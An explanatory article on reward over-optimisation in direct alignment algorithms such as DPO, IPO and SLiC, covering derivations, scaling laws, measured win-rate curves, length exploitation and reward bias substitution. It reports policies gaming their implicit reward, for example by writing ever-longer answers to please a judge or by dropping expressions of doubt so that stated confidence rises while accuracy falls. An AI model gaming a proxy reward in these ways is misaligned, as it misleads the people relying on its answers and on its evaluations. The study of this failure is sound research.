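# Reward over-optimisation in direct alignment algorithms and importance-sampling corrections against it

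## What are direct alignment algorithms, and how can they over-optimise a reward they never train?

Direct alignment algorithms (DAAs) train a language model on preferences. In each training example, a person or another model has marked one of two responses to the same prompt as better. A DAA adjusts the language model to raise the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The best-known example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023. Older methods first train a separate reward model to score responses, then train the language model to earn high scores. DAAs leave out the reward model, so they are simpler to run and need less compute.

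Like the methods they replaced, direct alignment algorithms can over-optimise, meaning that the quality of the model's responses rises and then falls as training continues, even while the training objective keeps improving. One proposed remedy is importance sampling, which reweights the stored comparisons towards the responses the model would now produce. Over-optimisation is surprising in a method with no reward model to exploit, and the explanation starts with the older pipeline.

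### Preference pairs and the RLHF pipeline

The older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained language model to imitate good answers. They then sample pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model, collect human choices between them, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

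A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (the "winner") and a rejected response y_l (the "loser"). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts an apology with an explanation and a new deadline. The rejected response advises the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it.

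To turn such choices into scores, RLHF relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a model of a rater who perceives each reward plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution and picks the response with the larger total. DPO depends on the fact that only the difference between rewards matters. If every response to a given prompt gained ten points of reward, the predicted choices would stay the same.

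The language model in training is the policy, written π: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The frozen model from which preference training starts, usually the fine-tuned one, is the reference model, π_ref. The reinforcement learning stage does not simply maximise reward. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

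KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms it is measured in nats. A policy that dropped half of the reference model's responses, by probability, and doubled the probability of the rest would have a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The coefficient β sets how heavily each nat is penalised, so a small β lets the policy drift further from the reference model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of responses it was trained on. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

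### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a change of variables makes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning unnecessary. Their derivation starts from the penalised objective above. For a single prompt, that objective is the average, over the policy's own responses, of r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

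log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) makes the probabilities under π_r sum to one. The quantity to minimise can then be written as KL(π‖π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is π_r.

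This result was known before DPO, but it is hard to use directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for human choices that contains the policy and the reference model and nothing else, and fitting it to the data by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

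L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ]

Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The policy generates no text during training.

The quantity β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] replaces the reward and is called the implicit reward. A response has a high implicit reward if the policy makes it more likely than the reference model does, and a low one if the policy makes it less likely. This form is general enough to stand in for any reward function, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Any reward function then matches one of this kind up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term affects neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy.

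The loss can require a large change in the policy on the basis of a single comparison. Suppose people would choose y_w over y_l nine times in ten. The reward gap is then log 9, about 2.2, and to express it the policy must raise the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of 9^(1/β) relative to the reference model. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the factor is 81. At their default of β = 0.1, it is about 3.5 billion. A change of about 25% per token (the word fragments a language model generates one by one) over a hundred tokens is enough to produce a factor that large, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities.

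The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. It gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues call this weight an importance weight, though it is not a ratio of two probabilities, which is what the term usually means in statistics.

DPO worked well enough to spread quickly. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

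### The wider family of losses

The name "direct alignment algorithms" comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They wrote the family as a single loss, E[g(z)], where z is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one:

z = β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

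The methods differ in the convex function g.

| Method | g(z) | What happens as z grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | The loss keeps falling towards zero without reaching it |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | (z − 1)² | The loss is lowest at z = 1 and rises beyond it |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | max(0, 1 − z) | The loss is zero from z = 1 onwards |

These are the logistic, squared and hinge losses of ordinary binary classification. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats predicting which of two responses won as a classification problem, and shows that any convex loss that slopes downwards at zero yields a preference-training method. It also generalises the DPO equivalence by showing that the policy that minimises such a loss is the one obtained by fitting a reward model with the same g and then optimising it perfectly under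 the KL penalty.

The equivalence holds only at the exact minimum of the loss, which training rarely reaches. The loss also has no explicit KL penalty, only β, which scales the log-ratios computed on stored responses. Tang and colleagues found that this generally restrains the policy differently from a KL penalty measured on the policy's own responses. IPO's quadratic form is an attempt to strengthen that restraint.

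Conventions differ between papers. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the original form of IPO, which pulls the plain log-ratio difference towards 1/(2τ), so a τ of 0.05 there corresponds to a β of 0.1 in the table. The SLiC row shows a later version of the method, which added the division by the reference model's probabilities. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for human feedback without that division, and its algorithm also had a supervised term.

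Zhao and colleagues also noted that their method could learn from feedback collected for a different model, which matters for importance sampling. DPO users also train on such feedback. In the original DPO experiments, the stored summarisation pairs came from a similar but separate fine-tuned model, and the dialogue pairs came from an unknown model. The data-collecting policy (whatever wrote the stored responses) is therefore often a different model from the reference model. When the original model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a stand-in on the preferred responses to narrow the mismatch.

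### How over-optimisation was first measured

The year before DPO, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimisation in RLHF. It started from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward model is an imperfect measure of human preference, so optimising hard for its score should eventually produce outputs that people like less. Measuring this effect with human raters would have taken a very large number of labels.

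Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the "gold" standard of true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on these labels, then optimised language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score as they did so. They used two optimisation methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

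One of their test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy (with 30,000 samples, the gold score for this one recovered to 0.55), but gold scores averaged over many prompts rose and then fell smoothly.

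For reinforcement learning the gold score fitted

R(d) = d · (a − b log d), with d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

where the policy before optimisation scores zero. Gao and colleagues call the constants α and β; the letters a and b keep them apart from the KL coefficient. Setting the derivative a − b log d − b to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b · e^(a/b − 1).

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The score is already 1.52 at 5 nats. It drops to 1.11 by 80 nats, and the whole gain is gone at about 148 nats. Reducing b from 0.4 to 1/3 moves the peak out to 55 nats and raises it to 2.46. Larger proxies had a similar effect in the experiments, where a single value of a worked for every proxy size and b decreased smoothly as the proxy grew. The formula has infinite slope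 at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues did not expect it to hold for very small amounts of optimisation. For best-of-n, a different curve, d(a − b·d), fitted better. They chose that form using data up to about 6 nats, and it then predicted results out to 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues think the score falls, rather than levelling off, mainly because of out-of-distribution responses, which the training data neither contain nor resemble. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. This was their interpretation of the curves, and they did not test it separately. Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting on it partly selects for noise, but expected quality still rises. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty acted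 like early stopping, halting the policy sooner on the same curve without raising the curve, although they warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

The original law left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) addresses this with a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. Beyond K ≈ log M, extra drift brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, the achievable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, which allows 50% more KL budget and about 22% more gain. The law closely fitted the results of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.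 These experiments optimised explicit proxy reward models, so they did not test how far the law applies to DAAs.

### What the term means without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues ended the 2023 DPO paper by asking how over-optimisation would appear in their method, and whether a slight late dip in their dialogue results was an example. The question is awkward because over-optimisation is usually defined using two rewards. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, define it as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. DPO has no separate proxy reward to raise, and the 2024 paper on direct alignment algorithms acknowledges that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for them.

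The implicit reward takes the place of a trained reward model, but the policy is already optimal for it at every step of training. When β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is substituted into the closed-form solution as the reward, the exponential becomes π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the reference probabilities cancel, Z(x) equals 1, and the optimal policy is π itself. In RLHF, a reward model may badly overrate a strange response without doing harm, provided that reinforcement learning never finds that response or the developer stops training in time. In a DAA, if the implicit reward of a bad response is too high, the policy is already producing that response too often.

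*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two approximations in RLHF. It converts pairwise choices into scores for single responses, and it assumes that a reward model will generalise to responses outside its training data. DPO's implicit reward must also generalise, from a limited set of stored pairs to everything the policy might write. Eliminating the reward model therefore does not remove the second approximation, though it is commonly said to. It also makes the problem harder to inspect, because the reward is now part of the policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the fault in DPO as an implicit reward that departs from human intent at higher KL budgets.

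For a DAA, over-optimisation therefore means that further training, or further drift from the reference model, lowers the true quality of the policy's responses while the training objective still improves. Drift can come from more training steps or from a smaller β. True quality has to be measured outside the algorithm, using people, a gold reward model or a judge model. A judge model's choices give a win rate, the share of comparisons in which it picks the policy's response over a fixed baseline response. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues observed that quality rose and then fell as the policy drifted under DPO, IPO and SLiC.

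Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, though the two can occur together. A model overfits when its loss on the training pairs keeps falling while its loss on fresh pairs from the same source rises, so a held-out set of pairs would reveal it. Such a set is not an adequate safeguard against over-optimisation, because it contains the same kind of responses as the training pairs, and the damage is in the policy's own responses, which may no longer resemble those in either set. The 2024 experiments support the distinction. Quality often began to fall before training had gone through the dataset once, and so before any pair had been repeated. The accuracy with which the implicit reward ranked pairs also bore little or no relation to win rate among models of the same size. The distinction depends partly on definitions, since Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting can itself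 count as a case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the measure.

A flawed preference dataset is a separate problem. Raters may choose what only looks right, as in a well-known case where a robotic hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A policy that fits such labels perfectly is still wrong, however little it drifts from the reference policy and however many pairs of the same kind it sees. Gao and colleagues excluded this source of error by using labels from a gold model, which were correct by definition, and quality still fell.

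With real data, it is harder to separate a bias in the labels from over-optimisation. Human comparisons tend to favour longer answers, and in earlier work that Rafailov and colleagues cite, models trained with DPO wrote longer and longer responses, but after a certain point their win rate stopped rising. The preference for length came from the labels, but making responses longer after the judge had stopped rewarding it was over-optimisation.

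## How is over-optimisation measured, and what do the measurements show?

Researchers measure over-optimisation in a direct alignment algorithm by saving copies of the policy (checkpoints) at several points in training and having each one respond to prompts it has not trained on. People or another model score the responses, and the researchers plot the scores against training steps or KL divergence. Over-optimisation appears as a rise in scores followed by a fall.

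### Curves for DPO, IPO and SLiC

The main set of such curves for DAAs comes from a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues. They used about 92,000 training pairs from the Reddit TL;DR dataset, in which each prompt is a Reddit post and people have compared short summaries of it. They started with open Pythia language models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They first gave each model supervised fine-tuning on TL;DR, then trained it on the preference pairs separately with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, giving 63 combinations of model size, method and β. Every preference-training run made one pass through the data (one epoch).

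Each policy summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the one in the dataset. The two appeared in random order because model judges can favour a summary because of its position. The study evaluated four intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model.

For all three methods, the win rate of the policies' summaries rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The same pattern appeared within single runs. Under loose constraints, the 6.9B policies did best after about a quarter of the epoch, then declined as their KL divergence kept rising, so most of the training data made them worse. With batches of 128 pairs, the peak came at about step 180, shortly after the learning rate reached its full value at step 150. The curves locate the peak only roughly because there were so few checkpoints.

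Smaller models performed worse. At the same settings, the 1B model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones, achieved low win rates and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to decline.

IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC. It generally ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β, and the 6.9B policy trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation. DPO and SLiC performed alike, although SLiC's loss, unlike DPO's, stops falling once the gap z between the implicit rewards exceeds 1. Removing the incentive to widen the gap therefore did not help noticeably, whereas IPO's penalty on a wide gap did. Part of IPO's advantage may be that it moved the policy less, since the same β allows different amounts of drift under different losses.

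Repeating the DPO and SLiC experiments with Gemma2-2B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogue dataset produced similar trends, so the hump is not specific to Pythia or to summarisation.

### Does the RLHF scaling law fit?

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d · (a − b log d) with d = √KL(π‖π_ref), using win rate in place of the gold score. Its root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself.

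This is limited support for the formula, because a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. The results therefore favour √KL over KL as the horizontal axis, but they do not distinguish the reinforcement learning law from the best-of-n law. Win rate also differs from a gold score in that it must lie between 0% and 100%, while the formula has no lower limit. Developers cannot use the law to predict where a new run will peak, because a and b have to be estimated from completed runs.

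### Larger models and longer training

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) report more recent curves in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They trained DPO policies as a baseline for their method, PEPO, which combines several policies trained on separate parts of the data. Their preference data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4-scored answers from several language models to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred response, and one of the others the rejected response.

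Barla and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and Yi-34B. They trained each with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, here roughly 1% of the total. They set β to 0.1 and evaluated the policy after every epoch on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of general instructions. The judge, Llama-3-70B, compared each response with one from the same model before preference training.

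For every starting model, DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then fell substantially. Over-optimisation therefore occurs beyond the small models of 2023, and with general instructions as well as summaries. These policies peaked after whole epochs, whereas the loosely constrained Pythia policies peaked within a quarter of an epoch. LoRA, the learning rate, the data and β could all contribute to the difference. Barla and colleagues plotted win rate against epochs, not KL divergence, so their curves do not show whether the two sets of policies peaked at similar KL divergences.

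These policies also saw the same pairs several times, unlike the Pythia policies, so ordinary overfitting could explain part of their decline.

### Why the training metrics miss the peak

Barla and colleagues tested a standard remedy for overfitting, which is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs. That checkpoint best predicts which stored response won, but it did not write the best responses. Higher validation loss went with better win rates, which suggests that the later declines are not ordinary overfitting.

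Rafailov and colleagues had already found that neither the loss nor the implicit reward's ranking accuracy predicted win rate well. In pretraining and instruction tuning, by contrast, a lower loss is a reasonable sign of a better model. IPO's ranking accuracy had a weak positive correlation with win rate, but only because larger models did better on both.

Metrics computed on stored responses can miss what the policy itself writes. Suppose one policy gives the preferred and rejected responses probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.01. Both make the preferred response five times as likely as the rejected one, so with the same reference model they have the same loss and the same ranking accuracy on this pair. But the first policy writes one of these two responses 60% of the time, and the second does so only 6% of the time. The loss does not depend on what the second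 policy writes the other 94% of the time, which could be excellent or nonsense. Ranking accuracy is even less informative than the loss, because it depends only on which response has the higher implicit reward.

A developer who wants to stop training at the right moment must therefore evaluate generated text. Figures from Barla and colleagues suggest that this is slow but possible during training, although they describe it as impossible. Generating and judging the AlpacaEval2 responses took about half an hour for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, compared with 3.6 hours for an epoch of DPO training. Evaluation would take more time for a run that peaks within an epoch and needs frequent checks. The judge's biases would also affect the choice of checkpoint, and the best-documented of these is a preference for longer responses.

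### Length exploitation

Length exploitation is the easiest form to observe because it only requires counting tokens. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on the TL;DR and HH datasets. Both datasets favour longer responses only slightly. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in HH, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in TL;DR.

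The trained policies wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything in it. A smaller β produced longer answers. The labels alone do not explain this increase, because a policy that just reproduced the raters' preferences would have written only slightly longer answers.

Park and colleagues looked for the cause of the length bias in the implicit reward. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on stored responses, but length accounted for 30% to 46% of its variation on responses the policy generated. They concluded that the bias emerges when the implicit reward extrapolates beyond its training data.

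Some of that correlation is arithmetic, however. The log-ratio in the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. When the policy generates the text, each token adds a non-negative amount on average, equal to the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions. Longer responses therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if the policy has learned nothing about length in training. For stored responses from another model, the average amount per token can be negative. The regression probably overstates how strongly the policy has learned to favour length, and the doubling of response length is more direct evidence of that preference.

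Rafailov and colleagues ran the same kind of regression across model sizes and KL budgets. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and more under a tight KL budget than under a loose one. The effect of the budget is hard to explain by arithmetic alone, since the average contribution of each token grows as the policy drifts. They hypothesise that a policy with limited capacity, or limited room to move, relies on the simplest features that distinguish winning responses from losing ones, such as length.

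The DPO loss itself may also contribute to longer outputs. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is inherently sensitive to length, whatever the raters prefer. The paper's modified likelihood reduced output length by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

### Does correcting for length remove the decline?

Park and colleagues proposed a direct correction. They subtracted a penalty of α for each token from the reward in the KL-penalised objective, then repeated the DPO derivation. The result is the ordinary DPO loss with one extra term:

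L = −E[ log σ( z + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ) ]

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. If the preferred response is 50 tokens longer and α is 0.01, the extra term is 0.5, which on its own predicts a 62% chance of winning. Length has then explained part of the preference, and the pair exerts less pressure on the policy. When the preferred response is the shorter one, the term is negative and the pair exerts more pressure.

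Length regularisation controlled response length and, on HH, also seemed to remove the early peak in win rate. Within the first 10% of an epoch, standard DPO with β = 0.1 almost doubled the length of its responses and reached its best win rate. Over the rest of the two epochs, its length and KL divergence increased but its win rate did not. The regularised policy improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO, at less than 40% of the KL divergence and a little over half the length. Park and colleagues suggested that standard DPO had quickly exploited the GPT-4 judge's bias towards long answers and then failed to learn subtler features of quality.

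Length exploitation does not explain over-optimisation in general, because a policy can also exploit its implicit reward in other ways. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same length correction to Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR, win rate still rose and then fell as the KL budget increased. The correction changed the shape of the curve and improved length-adjusted win rates, but it did worse than standard DPO at some KL budgets. They concluded that it did not alleviate over-optimisation and might even aggravate it.

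Park and colleagues' headline gains also need careful interpretation, because they come from comparing regularised policies with a small β to standard policies with a large one. In these comparisons, win rates improved by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR at matched average length. At equal β, Park and colleagues found a slight improvement on HH and a slight fall on TL;DR, and described neither as statistically significant. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same results in *Reward Bias Substitution* and dispute this for TL;DR at β = 0.05, where the correction lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. They consider the fall significant because the standard error of such a difference is only about 4 points with 256 responses per policy. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the judge's preference for long answers may have counted against the shorter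 summaries. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an independent test on Llama-2-70B in which the correction shortened responses but left the length-adjusted win rate flat or lower.

### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues give a general explanation for why such corrections work less well than hoped. A reward can depend on several correlated superficial features, such as length, a confident tone and flattery. When one is penalised, training still optimises the policy for reward and may push it towards the others. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

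Their main demonstration used reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, not a DAA. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) with a per-token penalty at three strengths, including zero, and four random seeds per strength. At the strongest penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence where they had started, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt take up words, so a policy penalised for length tends to drop them.

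Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU did not change, so this standard check would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues prove more broadly that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. Their proof compares policies trained on a reward before and after its dependence on length is removed. Removing it changes true quality by −ρ/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and quality among the reference model's responses. The correction therefore lowers quality if ρ is 0.5 and raises it by the same amount if ρ is −0.5. The fixed test set comes from a different distribution, so its scores are identical in both cases.

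Evaluators can check for substitution, where correcting one feature leads the policy to exploit others, by comparing responses from policies trained with and without the correction. They need to measure quality and several features besides the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had reported enough of this evidence to establish success. Their theory also covers DPO-style training, but they did not demonstrate substitution experimentally in a DAA. The closest evidence for DAAs is that the hump persists after length regularisation. Substitution would produce this result, but so would a policy that had been exploiting other features all along.

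### How reliable are the instruments?

The three sets of DAA experiments differ in almost every part of the measurement, so their win rates are not comparable with one another.

| Study | Policies | Preference data | Judge | Opponent | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues (main experiments) | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | TL;DR | GPT-4 Turbo | Summary in the dataset | 256 |
| Park and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR and HH | GPT-4 | Preferred response in the dataset | 256 |
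| Barla and colleagues | Four models, 7B to 34B | UltraFeedback | Llama-3-70B | Model before preference training | 805 |

Model judges can be strongly biased towards longer responses. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's win rates for 13-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in their responses. Such a bias inflates the early rise of the curve, when responses are getting longer. It should also make the later fall look smaller, because length still raises scores after quality has begun to drop. A decline that is visible despite this bias is therefore fairly good evidence that quality has fallen, although the true peak may come earlier than the measured one.

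At a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 256 prompts and 1.8 with 805, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints mean little. The evidence for a hump in the curves is that the same shape recurs across many settings.

A judge may also disagree with whoever labelled the training data. For TL;DR, people labelled the data and GPT-4 judged the results. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored the data and Llama-3-70B judged the results. A policy that learned the labellers' preferences perfectly could still score worse with a judge that had different preferences, and the resulting curve would look like over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using one gold reward model both to label the pairs and to score the results. This setup is less realistic, however. The gold model is itself a trained network, and its scores may be unreliable for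 the strange responses that a heavily optimised policy produces.

**KL divergence.** Researchers cannot sum over every possible response, so they estimate the KL divergence by averaging the log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. The estimate is right on average but can be noisy, because the log-ratio varies widely between responses and a modest sample may miss rare, extreme values. A policy that changes slightly on every prompt can also have the same average divergence as one that changes drastically on a few. KL divergence accumulates over tokens, so a policy that writes longer responses can have a higher KL divergence without diverging more at each token. This effect did not dominate the results of Park and colleagues, who found only a weak correlation between length and KL divergence across their runs.

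The results also depend on how researchers generate the responses. Rafailov and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which draws from the policy's full distribution, including unlikely responses. Barla and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. A policy that has moved some probability onto bad responses could look worse under temperature-1 sampling than under greedy decoding.

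**Scale.** Rafailov and colleagues stopped at 6.9 billion parameters for lack of computing power, and Barla and colleagues used a single random seed. Larger models over-optimised less within the Pythia family, but the 34B model still declined, so the problem had not disappeared at that scale. Because the 34B model differed from the Pythia models in its data, training method and judge, the comparison cannot show how quickly over-optimisation diminishes as models grow, or whether it keeps diminishing.

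## Why does the training loss leave room for exploitation?

The loss of a direct alignment algorithm depends only on differences between responses in the dataset, so it does not determine how much probability the policy gives to anything else. DPO's loss also keeps falling as the policy pushes the two responses in a pair further apart, no matter how far apart they already are.

### What a preference pair constrains

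To show how little the pairs determine, Rafailov and colleagues rewrote the loss in 2024 using vectors. Imagine a list with one entry for every possible combination of prompt and response. The policy's entries are its log-ratios, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). Each preference pair i has a query vector q_i over the same list, with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the difference between the pair's log-ratios, so the loss becomes

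L = Σ_i g( β · q_iᵀ (log π − log π_ref) )

where g is the convex function that distinguishes DPO, IPO and SLiC. The query vectors form the rows of a matrix Q, and with DPO's g the problem is ordinary logistic regression on Q.

The null space of Q contains every change to the log-probabilities that leaves all the differences, and therefore the loss, unchanged. This space is enormous because the TL;DR dataset gives Q about 92,000 rows, while a single post has about 10^141 possible 30-token summaries with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The loss is convex in the log-probabilities but flat along all these directions, so it can have many minima.

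Rafailov and colleagues' Proposition 1 states when some of those minima put probability on out-of-distribution responses. It has two conditions:

- Some non-zero change to the log-probabilities of the stored responses alone leaves every difference within a pair the same.
- Every prompt has at least one possible response that the data do not contain.

If both hold, the loss has infinitely many minima that assign probability to responses outside the data. The proof starts with a policy that minimises the loss, then lowers the log-probabilities of the stored responses in a way that preserves the differences. The probabilities now add up to less than one, so the proof assigns the missing probability to a response that appears in no pair. Every query vector has a zero for that response, so the loss stays at its minimum. Lowering the log-probabilities by different amounts produces different policies.

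Real datasets easily satisfy the condition on unseen responses. Any preference dataset also satisfies the other condition, because lowering the log-probability of every stored response by the same amount leaves the differences unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues consider this condition harder to meet and suggest contradictory labels as one way to meet it. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), the source of the construction, gives a different reason why contradictory labels matter. If one response wins every comparison, the logistic loss has no finite minimum for the proof to start from.

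For example, suppose there are three possible responses. One label prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and y₃ never appears. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability. The total DPO loss is −log σ(z) − log σ(−z), which has its minimum of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, at z = 0. The policy reaches this minimum by making y₁ and y₂ equally likely. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) do so, and according to Rafailov and colleagues, so do (0, 0, 1). Strictly, the log-ratios are undefined when a probability is zero, but (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) has exactly the same loss as (0.5, 0.5, 0), even though y₃ could be gibberish.

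The same problem arises when the labels are unevenly split. If y₁ wins nine comparisons out of ten and β is 1, the loss is lowest when y₁ is nine times as likely as y₂. The probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.09, 0.01, 0.9) both satisfy that condition.

### Does RLHF allow the same solutions?

A reward model fitted to these labels would have no information about y₃ either. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem is nevertheless worse for DPO. They prove that any policy obtained by fitting a reward model perfectly and then optimising it perfectly with PPO also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be obtained this way.

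In their example, the reference model gives three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the data contain a single pair in which y₁ beats y₂. If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is zero when b is zero, so (0.1, 0, 0.9) and (1, 0, 0) both minimise it. PPO cannot reach (0.1, 0, 0.9) because the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential, which leaves y₃ at zero. Zeng and colleagues extend the example to other splits between y₁ and y₃, and conclude that developers should not use DPO when the data cover the possible responses poorly.

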